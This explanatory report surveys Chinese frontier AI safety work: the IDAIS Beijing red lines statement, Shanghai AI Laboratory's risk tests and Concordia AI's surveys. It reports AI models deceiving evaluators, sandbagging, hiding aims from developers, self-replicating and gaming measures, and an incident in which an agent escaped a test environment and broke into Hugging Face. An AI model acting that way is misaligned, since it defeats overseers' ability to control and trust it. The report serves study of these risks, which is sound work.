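# Chinese scientists and frontier AI safety: the Beijing red lines statement and the expert community behind it

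## The Beijing statement on AI red lines, March 2024

The Beijing statement on AI red lines is a short declaration that scientists, governance experts and company executives from China and abroad agreed on at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do and outlines how governments might enforce those limits. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial gatherings of senior scientists that began in October 2023. The English version is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

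The signatories were concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They feared misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as through cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. They also feared loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A red line marks a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never have or show.

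Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who welcomes work on *anquan* may be thinking of runaway AI, hackers, or both. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published the first IDAIS statement in both languages in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Where the English version recommends audits of developers' "information security and model safety", the Chinese version uses *anquan* in both places. The Beijing statement's Chinese title also uses *anquan*, and it does not mention red lines. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, translates the title as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus".

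People who take part in an unofficial dialogue cannot commit their governments or, usually, their employers, but they can agree on wording, carry it to officials, and keep talking when the officials have stopped. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recounts that official talks between the United States and China on AI safety paused in 2024, and that the two governments did not say they would reopen them until the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. IDAIS met in Shanghai and London during the pause.

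### The signatories and the meeting

The central figures on the Chinese side are three professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤). Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, its College of AI, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which later co-hosted an IDAIS meeting. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yao and Zhang started IDAIS with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

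Xue Lan (薛澜), who works on governance, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He did not sign the first IDAIS statement but signed the next three. AI Safety in China summarised an interview he gave a week after the Beijing meeting, in which he argued that countries share an obvious interest in a few "bottom lines", above all against losing control of AI. He thought these could become global rules, like those for civil aviation safety, while each country dealt with the ordinary risks of AI in its own way.

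The official list of signatories, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has 24 names for Beijing, 13 of them from the Chinese side. Besides the three Tsinghua professors, these are:

- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs
- Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, the founding chairman, chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute
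- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Yang Yaodong of Peking University
- Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance
- Tian Tian, chief executive of the company RealAI, and the investor Edward Tian

The other 11 include Bengio, Russell, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the law scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Sources differ slightly on who signed. AI Safety in China also counted 24 signatories in spring 2024 but said they included British government officials, and the current list has none. Another IDAIS page tags a twenty-fifth person, Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum.

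The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with BAAI at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. On the first day, the participants compared research agendas and possible forms of regulation, then produced the statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model developer 01.AI, who is not on the list of signatories.

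The claim that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement" comes from FAR.AI's own report of the event, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and the IDAIS site repeats it. The organisers are therefore the only sources for the claim, and they named no official or ministry and quoted nobody from the government. Their report is also imprecise on at least one point. It lists Hinton among the attendees in Beijing, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a July 2025 trip to Shanghai as apparently his first visit to China, so he may have joined by video. The officials may well have been enthusiastic, but a press release would describe politeness to eminent guests in much the same way.

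### The five red lines

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "Substantially" help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons |
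| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | "Consistently" cause its designers or regulators to misjudge how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines |

The signatories said the list was not exhaustive and planned to extend it at later meetings. The red lines on replication, power seeking and deception mainly concern loss of control, while the one on weapons mainly concerns misuse. The line on cyberattacks falls between the two because it applies only to AI acting "autonomously". A model that helps a criminal who directs every step of a break-in does not cross it, however much money the victim loses.

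The wording on self-improvement is the most topical now. Suppose AI writes most of a laboratory's code, including the code that trains the next model, while engineers set the goals, review the changes and decide what to run. The next model counts, since the signatories extended the ban from exact copies to new systems "of similar or greater abilities". But people approve the work and take part in it, so on the most natural reading the laboratory does not cross the line.

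The signatories wrote "should be able to", so they ruled out the capability as well as the act. If the same AI could run the whole cycle without the engineers, it has crossed the line even if they always take part. Finding out would require a controlled test that withdraws human help and measures how far the system gets. The share of code that AI writes is very weak evidence of this capability.

The phrase "approval and assistance" sets two conditions. An engineer who tells an AI agent to improve the training code over the weekend has given approval but no assistance. One who clicks "accept" on hundreds of changes a day has explicitly approved each of them, though hardly in the sense the scientists meant. AI that writes most of a laboratory's code under real human direction therefore does not cross the red line for that reason alone. But it does bring the laboratory closer to the point where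 human direction becomes a formality, and the statement includes no test for recognising that point.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. Three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, went further in September during the UN General Assembly. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

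The other lines have measurement problems of their own, and nearly all of them sit in an adverb or an adjective.

An AI agent that opens a cloud account to finish a job has increased its power. Whether it did so "unduly" depends on what its user allowed and expected, so a score on a standard test cannot settle whether the action was a violation.

"Substantially" needs a baseline. A tester has to decide whether to compare people who have the AI with people who have a search engine, a textbook or an expert colleague, and whether to test novices or trained biologists. The scientists faced this problem two years later in their London statement, which appears in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They wrote that controlled studies show "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation" over internet access alone, and that, as of mid-2025, AI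 could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The Beijing wording supports both a strict reading, in which current systems are at or past the weapons line, and a lenient one, in which a better protocol is still a long way from a weapon.

The red line on cyberattacks is defined by real-world harm, but the tests run on practice networks, so someone has to judge how much money an attack that succeeds there would cost in the real world.

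Deception may be the hardest red line to test for. It is unclear how often a model must mislead its evaluators to do so "consistently", whether in one test out of twenty or in most of them. The better a system is at hiding what it can do, the cleaner its test record will be, so a good result can't rule out a highly deceptive system.

The signatories called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before there was a serious risk of crossing them. Shanghai AI Laboratory later did part of that work, producing tests and numerical thresholds for several of the same dangers.

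### The enforcement plan

The signatories wanted each government to start by immediately requiring developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or capability. The government would then know which advanced systems exist within its borders and have "levers" to stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating. The signatories gave no figures for the thresholds. Compute is easier to check in advance, but a fixed limit becomes outdated as developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but it depends on measurements that the red lines lack.

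Under the plan, regulators in each country would adopt globally aligned requirements, and the country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its regulations met the global standard. Each country would be responsible for checking individual models. The signatories thought that this arrangement would effectively prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach red lines.

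That seems too strong. Losing foreign customers would hurt a company that sells AI services abroad, but it would do much less to restrain a military programme or the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without buying access. The plan also needs an auditor that all the major powers accept, and none existed. Researchers have kept proposing similar ideas. In October 2026, about 400 of them called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

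The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, through rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This reverses the arrangement in which a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous. The standard is hard to meet because, although a test can show that a model has an ability, a failure to find one may only mean that the testers did not ask in the right way. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the scientists' next meeting, acknowledges that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee safety.

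Finally, the signatories called on developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Some of them seem to have found that figure hard to defend on their own. Within weeks of the meeting, Zhang Hongjiang told a roundtable that at least 10 or 15% should go to safety and security, and cited the nuclear equipment industry, where he said the share is 95%. AI Safety in China, which reported the remarks, noted that Zhang Ya-Qin had also publicly called for less than a third. The statement did not define what counts as safety spending either. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a Chinese company could in good faith count its ordinary cybersecurity work.

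None of this is binding on companies. The signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang attracted notice because neither had voiced much concern about frontier risks before, but the newsletter pointed out that signing did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any concrete measure. Neither executive is listed as a signatory for Venice or Shanghai, although Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice.

### From Oxford to London

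Much of the Beijing plan was already in the statement from the first meeting, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The scientists there recommended mandatory registration, "including open-source copies and derivatives", independent audits, and the one-third share for safety. They also called for clear red lines, without saying what those lines were, and wanted governments to be able to immediately terminate any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. The two statements work better together, because the Beijing statement lists the red lines but drops the demand for immediate termination.

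In Venice in September 2024, the group proposed a graded system of assurance. This was new, though the statement's main idea, that AI safety is a global public good, had already appeared in the Oxford text. Governments would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below them would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and independent experts might have to approve it before further training or release. The signatories cited the Beijing red lines as an example of what developers must prove they will not cross. They also proposed an international body to bring national safety authorities together, and publicly funded research into ways for states to verify one another's claims.

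At the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which Yao's institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted, the scientists wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Earlier statements had treated loss of control largely as a future danger. The scientists asked for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI found that much of the rest was similar to statements from previous meetings.

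At the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the group shifted its focus to misuse by non-state actors, first in cyberattacks and then in biology, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a more distant danger. Its proposals were also more specific than before. It called on governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, delay, and to write them into a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The scientists thought delay especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after release. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The English version says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

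The London statement also included a dated forecast, which is rare in documents of this kind. The signatories expected that, if current trends continued, even non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would be able to use some "state-level" means of cyberattack within a year, by about April 2027. In June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also said they expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, CyberScoop reported.

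Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since published evidence that bears on the forecast. At the start of November 2026, its head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed this largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which criminals combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These made attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. But they exploited old weaknesses, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and good basic security would have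 prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The scientists were right about the direction, but by November there was no sign of the level they predicted. Fast, persistent attacks that try many targets are a serious problem, but they are not what people usually mean by a state-level capability. The gap may be closing. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. That result shows what models can do in a test, while the forecast is about what people with few resources can obtain and use. The forecast period ends in April, and people will probably disagree about whether the forecast came true because the signatories never specified which state-level capabilities they meant.

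## Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a non-profit research institute that opened in 2020 with state funding. It builds the Intern (书生) family of AI models and also tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025, the month it co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, it published a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results of applying that framework to 18 models.

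### Zhou Bowen and the AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the laboratory's director and chief scientist, did not sign the Beijing statement. But he chairs a national standards group on AI safety, which gives him a more direct way to influence Chinese rules than signing an unofficial declaration would. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he criticised AI companies in the magazine of China's internet regulator for building models first and adding guardrails later.

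Zhou and his colleagues set out the laboratory's approach in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They argue that AI capability and safety should advance together, along the 45-degree diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. The word "law" overstates the idea's precision, because the axes have no common unit and nobody can say whether a given model is above or below the diagonal.

The paper's more practical idea is the yellow line, which is nearly the same as the early-warning threshold the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice three months earlier.

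Zhou explained his law in simpler terms to 范 and 江 (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, by comparing AI development to climbing a mountain. He said climbers need a firm footing for each step up but should not stand still for the sake of safety. This is close to the government's formula of balancing development and security, and Zhou praised the leadership for sticking to it.

### From a threat to a threshold

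The laboratory wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they meant it as an example for developers to adopt, so it is not binding.

A tester who follows the framework starts with an outcome that would be unacceptable, which is the red line. The tester then works back to concrete scenarios that could lead to it, which supply the yellow lines. Each scenario combines a deployment environment (where the model runs and with what resources), a threat source (who or what would cause the harm, which may be the model itself) and an enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do). Tests of that capability then place the model in one of three zones:

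- **Green:** the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control the release.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

In biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". For the environment in which a model is used, the laboratory distinguished four kinds of user, from novices at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers. The threat source is people who want to obtain a known pathogen, make one more harmful or develop a new one. One of the capabilities is troubleshooting, which means working out why a laboratory procedure fails. Inexperienced groups often get stuck on practical work, so help with it could matter more than textbook facts.

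The laboratory measured troubleshooting with two existing tests. In BioLP-Bench, a model has to find an error planted in a written procedure, and human experts succeed 38.4% of the time. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about procedures that have gone wrong, and experts answer 79.0% of them correctly. The experts' average error rate across the two tests is 41.3%, which the laboratory set as the yellow line. A model crosses the line if its error rate is lower.

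OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to leaving the green zone. It beat the experts on BioLP-Bench with 45.1% but fell short of them on ProtocolQA with 64.8%, so its average error rate was about 45%, which kept it just inside the zone. But the testers had made little effort to draw out the models' best performance, and the laboratory thought that better prompting might already move some models out of the green zone.

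Expert performance is a sensible warning threshold, although averaging lets a weak result on one test cancel out a better-than-expert result on the other. The thresholds for hazardous knowledge are less reliable. They combine expert scores, which come from only two specialists in each subject, with 80% targets that the laboratory partly described as preliminary. All the models beat the biology specialists' 60.5%, including a small Qwen model from Alibaba that scored 73.5%, so this part of the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. High scores may also have little practical significance. The laboratory cited earlier studies in which AI gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone, even though GPT-4 could answer 60–75% of the questions in the same test series.

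The laboratory's formula for the knowledge thresholds also counts refusals of harmful requests in a model's favor. Only Claude 4 Sonnet and the small Llama-3.1-8B stay on the green side for biology, largely because they refuse so often. But 13 of the 18 models have open weights, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to refuse less. The score for an open-weight model therefore includes a safeguard that its developer cannot keep in place.

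### The results of July 2025

| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Main result | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks | Best scores of 25% and 41.7% | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and refusals | Two models beat experts at finding errors in procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion | Conversations with people and with another model | Success with people in 41–63% of conversations | Most yellow |
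| Deception | Honesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Honesty scores from 45% to 94% | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model hides its real aim from its developers | No model crossed the yellow line | All green |
| Self-replication | Whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of itself | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
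| Collusion | Fraud by groups of AI agents | Newer models tended to be less safe | None given |

The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory wrote of "all recent frontier AI models", but it left out some of the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. This omission matters most in biology, where the laboratory tested only the weaker Sonnet despite noting that Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of its biological abilities.

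#### Cyberattacks

DeepSeek-R1 did best on CyBench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on PACEbench, which the laboratory built to imitate real attacks. No model completed a multi-stage attack or got past a well-configured firewall. That finding soon became outdated, since two models had solved the British AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test by December 2026.

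The laboratory put the yellow lines at a 40% success rate on CyBench and 50% on PACEbench. It based both figures on its own results and gave no further argument for them, and each is above the best model's score. Four models would have crossed a line at 20% on CyBench. Other developers' frontier safety frameworks also often leave the reasons for their thresholds unstated, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from an Oxford-led group. According to the abstract of the laboratory's report, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but in the detailed discussion the laboratory could not rule out that frontier models had done so.

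The laboratory found that more capable models had lower safety scores and called this an "inherent trade-off". Much of the trade-off comes from how the scores are calculated. The safety score for hacking is one minus the success rate, so a model that gets better at hacking must get a worse safety score, however good its safeguards are, and no model could follow the AI-45° Law on that measure.

#### Persuasion

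In the largest experiment, 8,913 people discussed topics such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars with one of ten models, which tried to move them away from their original opinion. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 63.1% of conversations and Qwen-2.5-72B in 41.1%. Only Claude 4 Sonnet crossed the 60% yellow line with human listeners. The laboratory based its conclusion that most models are in the yellow zone on separate tests in which the models had to persuade o4-mini, and it found o4-mini easier to persuade than people.

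Even the human figures probably overstate the effect. The laboratory counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, and it described no comparison group that had a neutral conversation. Someone who starts at the bottom of a ten-point scale can only move up, and some people would give a slightly different number after any discussion. Between 15% and 28% of the conversations moved people away from the intended position.

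#### Deception, AI research and self-replication

The laboratory tested honesty with a test called MASK. The tester asks a model a neutral question to learn what it believes, then puts it in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and checks whether the two answers match. Claude 4 Sonnet was consistent 93.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 45.2%. Size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored about 56%. The test detects when a model contradicts itself, which is better evidence of dishonesty than a wrong answer.

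The test for "uncontrolled AI research" looked for models that seem to follow their developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. It did not measure whether a model can do AI research, so the green result is not evidence of how close AI is to improving itself without human help, the ability the Beijing scientists wanted to rule out.

Self-replication is contentious for a different reason. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have reported that AI models copied themselves, but critics dispute what this means because the researchers set up the tests to make copying possible. Copying under those conditions is weak evidence that a model would do it unasked or succeed against real defences.

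### The update of February 2026

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covered six Chinese developers, up from two. The additions included ByteDance and Zhipu AI, whose executives had signed the Beijing statement.

The update covers five areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** PACEbench grew from 15 to 32 test environments.
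- **Persuasion:** The newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than the previous generation in conversations with other models.
- **Deception:** Contaminating just 1–5% of the training data with flawed examples was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- **AI research:** The team studied agents that pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools. It also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear decline in their safety.
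- **Self-replication:** A new scenario tested how agents behave under repeated threats of termination.

This time the laboratory also tested remedies. The best result was in persuasion, where a new training method cut AI models' shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without reducing the models' general abilities. The method makes models harder to persuade, but it does not protect people from persuasive models. For cyberattacks, the team set attacking and defending AI agents against each other, which raised the share of software flaws that the defenders repaired.

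The other remedies were less effective. Reducing the share of flawed training examples brought only "marginal but measurable" gains in honesty. Safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against bad habits. These results are useful because developers might otherwise rely on reminders, which are the easiest safeguard to add.

Liu and colleagues did not update the tests in biology and chemistry, even though the laboratory had been least able to give reassurance in this area. Their abstract and introduction also do not give an overall verdict by zone like the one in 2025. The update does not place GPT-5.2, for example, in either the green or the yellow zone for biology.

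### How much a clean result proves

The laboratory's main finding in July 2025 was that no model had crossed a red line, but in several areas it had no test that could have detected a crossing. It wrote that current cyberattack benchmarks are not realistic enough and that security experts should make the final judgement. On persuasion, it acknowledged that single conversations cannot reveal mass manipulation. For biology and chemistry, it proposed numerical thresholds only for the yellow lines.

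One of the Beijing signatories now thinks that AI may have crossed some of the 2024 red lines. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, told 程 (2026), in *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够*, that he was worried by an incident in July 2026. During testing, an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether this crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks is debatable, because that line requires serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Zhang was alarmed that a model without any malicious design had done it, and said the amount of harm was not what made the event important. The Shanghai hacking tests would probably have missed this danger, because they measure whether a model can carry out an assigned attack, not whether it will start one by itself.

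The laboratory also develops AI models, so it is evaluating its competitors. Its published scores show no obvious national bias, since the Chinese models did poorly on honesty and on refusing dangerous requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet did well on both. The larger problem is that neither list of models includes one from the laboratory's own Intern family, so it has published no comparable scores for the models it controls most. In July 2026 it launched a platform meant to take scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. In its 2025 report, the laboratory named the automation of biological experiments as a potentially high-impact AI ability that it had not assessed.

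Outsiders can check much of the work, because many of the question sets are public and the laboratory ran many of its tests on Inspect, free software from the British AI Security Institute. Such checks are worthwhile because the 2025 report contains careless errors. For example, its conclusions on hacking give DeepSeek-V3 a success rate of 25% and DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 7.5%, but its results table gives 10% for V3 and 25% for R1. Only the table's figures fit the laboratory's argument about reasoning models.

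The Shanghai tests share much of their material with British and American ones, and differ mainly in how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluator METR, lists "full capability elicitation" as one such element, meaning that developers intend to test in ways that do not underestimate a model. The Shanghai team ran its biology tests under what it called "low-elicitation conditions" and allowed only one run of up to 30 messages for each CyBench challenge. It also used proprietary models through the same interfaces as ordinary customers, where hidden filters can affect the answers. The British institute, by contrast, has agreements with leading developers that let it test some models before release.

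The laboratory concedes most of this. It described its yellow lines as a preliminary reference and called for detailed threat modelling before anyone relies on them. It also acknowledged that multiple-choice questions poorly imitate a real plot, that it had not run trials of how much AI helps people with dangerous biology, and that its results could be out of date within months. That is a reasonable defence of an early attempt in a field that, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues, still lacks a stable scientific consensus. But it supports using the scores to decide which models need closer study, not to declare any of them safe.

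Some Chinese developers are at least taking part in this kind of work. In November 2026, five people from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Helping to write a risk framework goes further than signing the Beijing statement, but it doesn't commit a developer to hold back a model that fails the tests.

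## Concordia AI's reports on the state of AI safety in China

Concordia AI (安远AI), led by Brian Tse, is a social enterprise in Beijing that describes itself as the only one in China focused on AI safety and governance. It helped write Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework and the later one with Z.AI. Its *State of AI Safety in China* surveys research, policy, company practice and opinion, with editions in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026.

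Concordia AI's funding is only partly public. The second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) states that no government or political group funds Concordia AI, but that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, none of which related to the report. The report does not name the companies or give amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether Concordia AI was assessing its own clients.

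Concordia AI also trains researchers, advises on Chinese policy and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and Yoshua Bengio spoke at the forum it held in Shanghai in July 2024, according to Concordia AI (2024). Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Ng said American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

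### Companies, regulators and the public

The first edition, about 160 pages long, found that Chinese developers had "largely adopted a passive approach" to frontier risks. They had published general ethics principles, and the tests they disclosed mostly covered truthfulness and toxic content, not dangerous abilities. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post, reproduces the report's executive summary.

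Seven months later, Zhou, Ng and Tse found that developers disclosed more but had much the same priorities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek had explained how they trained new models to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content. DeepSeek said its ultimate objective for DeepSeek-V2 was alignment with human values, but its technical paper did not discuss testing the model against any safety benchmark. Companies' internal practices remained "largely a black box".

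Ant Group, a financial technology company, said that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Concordia AI acknowledged that nobody outside the company could verify this, but thought that Ant's leading role in writing a security-testing standard partly supported it. That was rather generous, because writing a standard shows some interest in the subject but is hardly evidence of how many people work on it.

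By autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting more safety work, including a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from gaming the measures that score them. But published test results were still rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch day.

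That count makes the companies look worse than a count by company would. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast about a two-week visit, says that five out of ten companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because a company that publishes results for one flagship model may release dozens of others without any. Companies may also test in private, but outsiders can't use those tests to judge whether a release was safe.

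The reports also track how the government responds to the experts' concerns. In 2023, Concordia AI found that China had an algorithm registry and a system of safety reviews that regulators could use to address frontier risks but had not. In February 2024, a national standards committee told developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. The committee set no concrete tests for these risks, but for ordinary content it required developers to check at least 4,000 samples of training data and reach 96% compliance.

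Ng explained in *AI Policy in China* that the May 2024 first draft of a more authoritative standard left out the long-term risks. The same committee then discussed frontier risks at length in its AI Safety Governance Framework. This is consistent with Chinese scientists influencing regulators, but officials could also have found the ideas abroad. Ng noted that official study materials for a major party meeting in July 2024 referred favourably to European AI legislation, the international safety summits and some American standards.

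Concordia AI has acknowledged that it has little good evidence on public opinion about AI. In 2023, it found that the existing surveys were old and small and often asked imprecise questions. They gave weak evidence that people expected more benefit than harm from AI. In one survey, the public and AI scholars saw an existential risk in artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) but still wanted to develop it. Concordia AI inferred that they thought the risk was controllable, although people might also accept an uncontrolled risk because they fear falling behind other countries.

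The second edition added only one relevant poll, which the state-backed news outlet The Paper ran in March 2024. It found that 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. The pollsters did not clearly define "loss of control" or ask how people weighed the dangers against the benefits, and many people who are not especially worried would agree that it "might" happen.

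### Counting papers and research groups

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI built a database of papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The database included only work on frontier models, defined as large models and AI models for scientific research. Zhou, Ng and Tse found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven.

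The restriction to frontier models makes the sample clearer but also affects the findings. In 2023, Concordia AI wrote that several Chinese groups had "extensively explored" interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), especially in computer vision. In 2024, it described interpretability research on frontier models as relatively lacking. This difference does not necessarily mean that Chinese researchers had lost interest, because much of their work used smaller models that the new database excluded.

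To identify the leading groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. It called a group "key" if at least one person held that position on at least three papers. A group with one professor who had led three papers would therefore qualify, but a group with three professors who had each led two separate papers would not, despite having six papers in total.

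The number of key groups fell from 13 in the first edition to 11 in the second, even though the field was growing:

| Step | Groups left |
|---|---|
| October 2023 list | 13 |
| Remove five with too few relevant publications since 2023 | 8 |
| Merge two Tsinghua groups whose relevant work Huang Minlie led | 7 |
| Add four, from ByteDance, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua | 11 |

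The total fell because of the new three-paper rule, which Zhou, Ng and Tse called "a much higher bar for inclusion". Monthly output of Chinese safety research more than doubled in the same period, so comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that the research was shrinking.

The list's definition of "Chinese" is also broad. It includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance, whose researchers did the relevant work in the United States. That is reasonable for a survey of scientists, but it makes the list a poorer guide to what Chinese institutions are doing.

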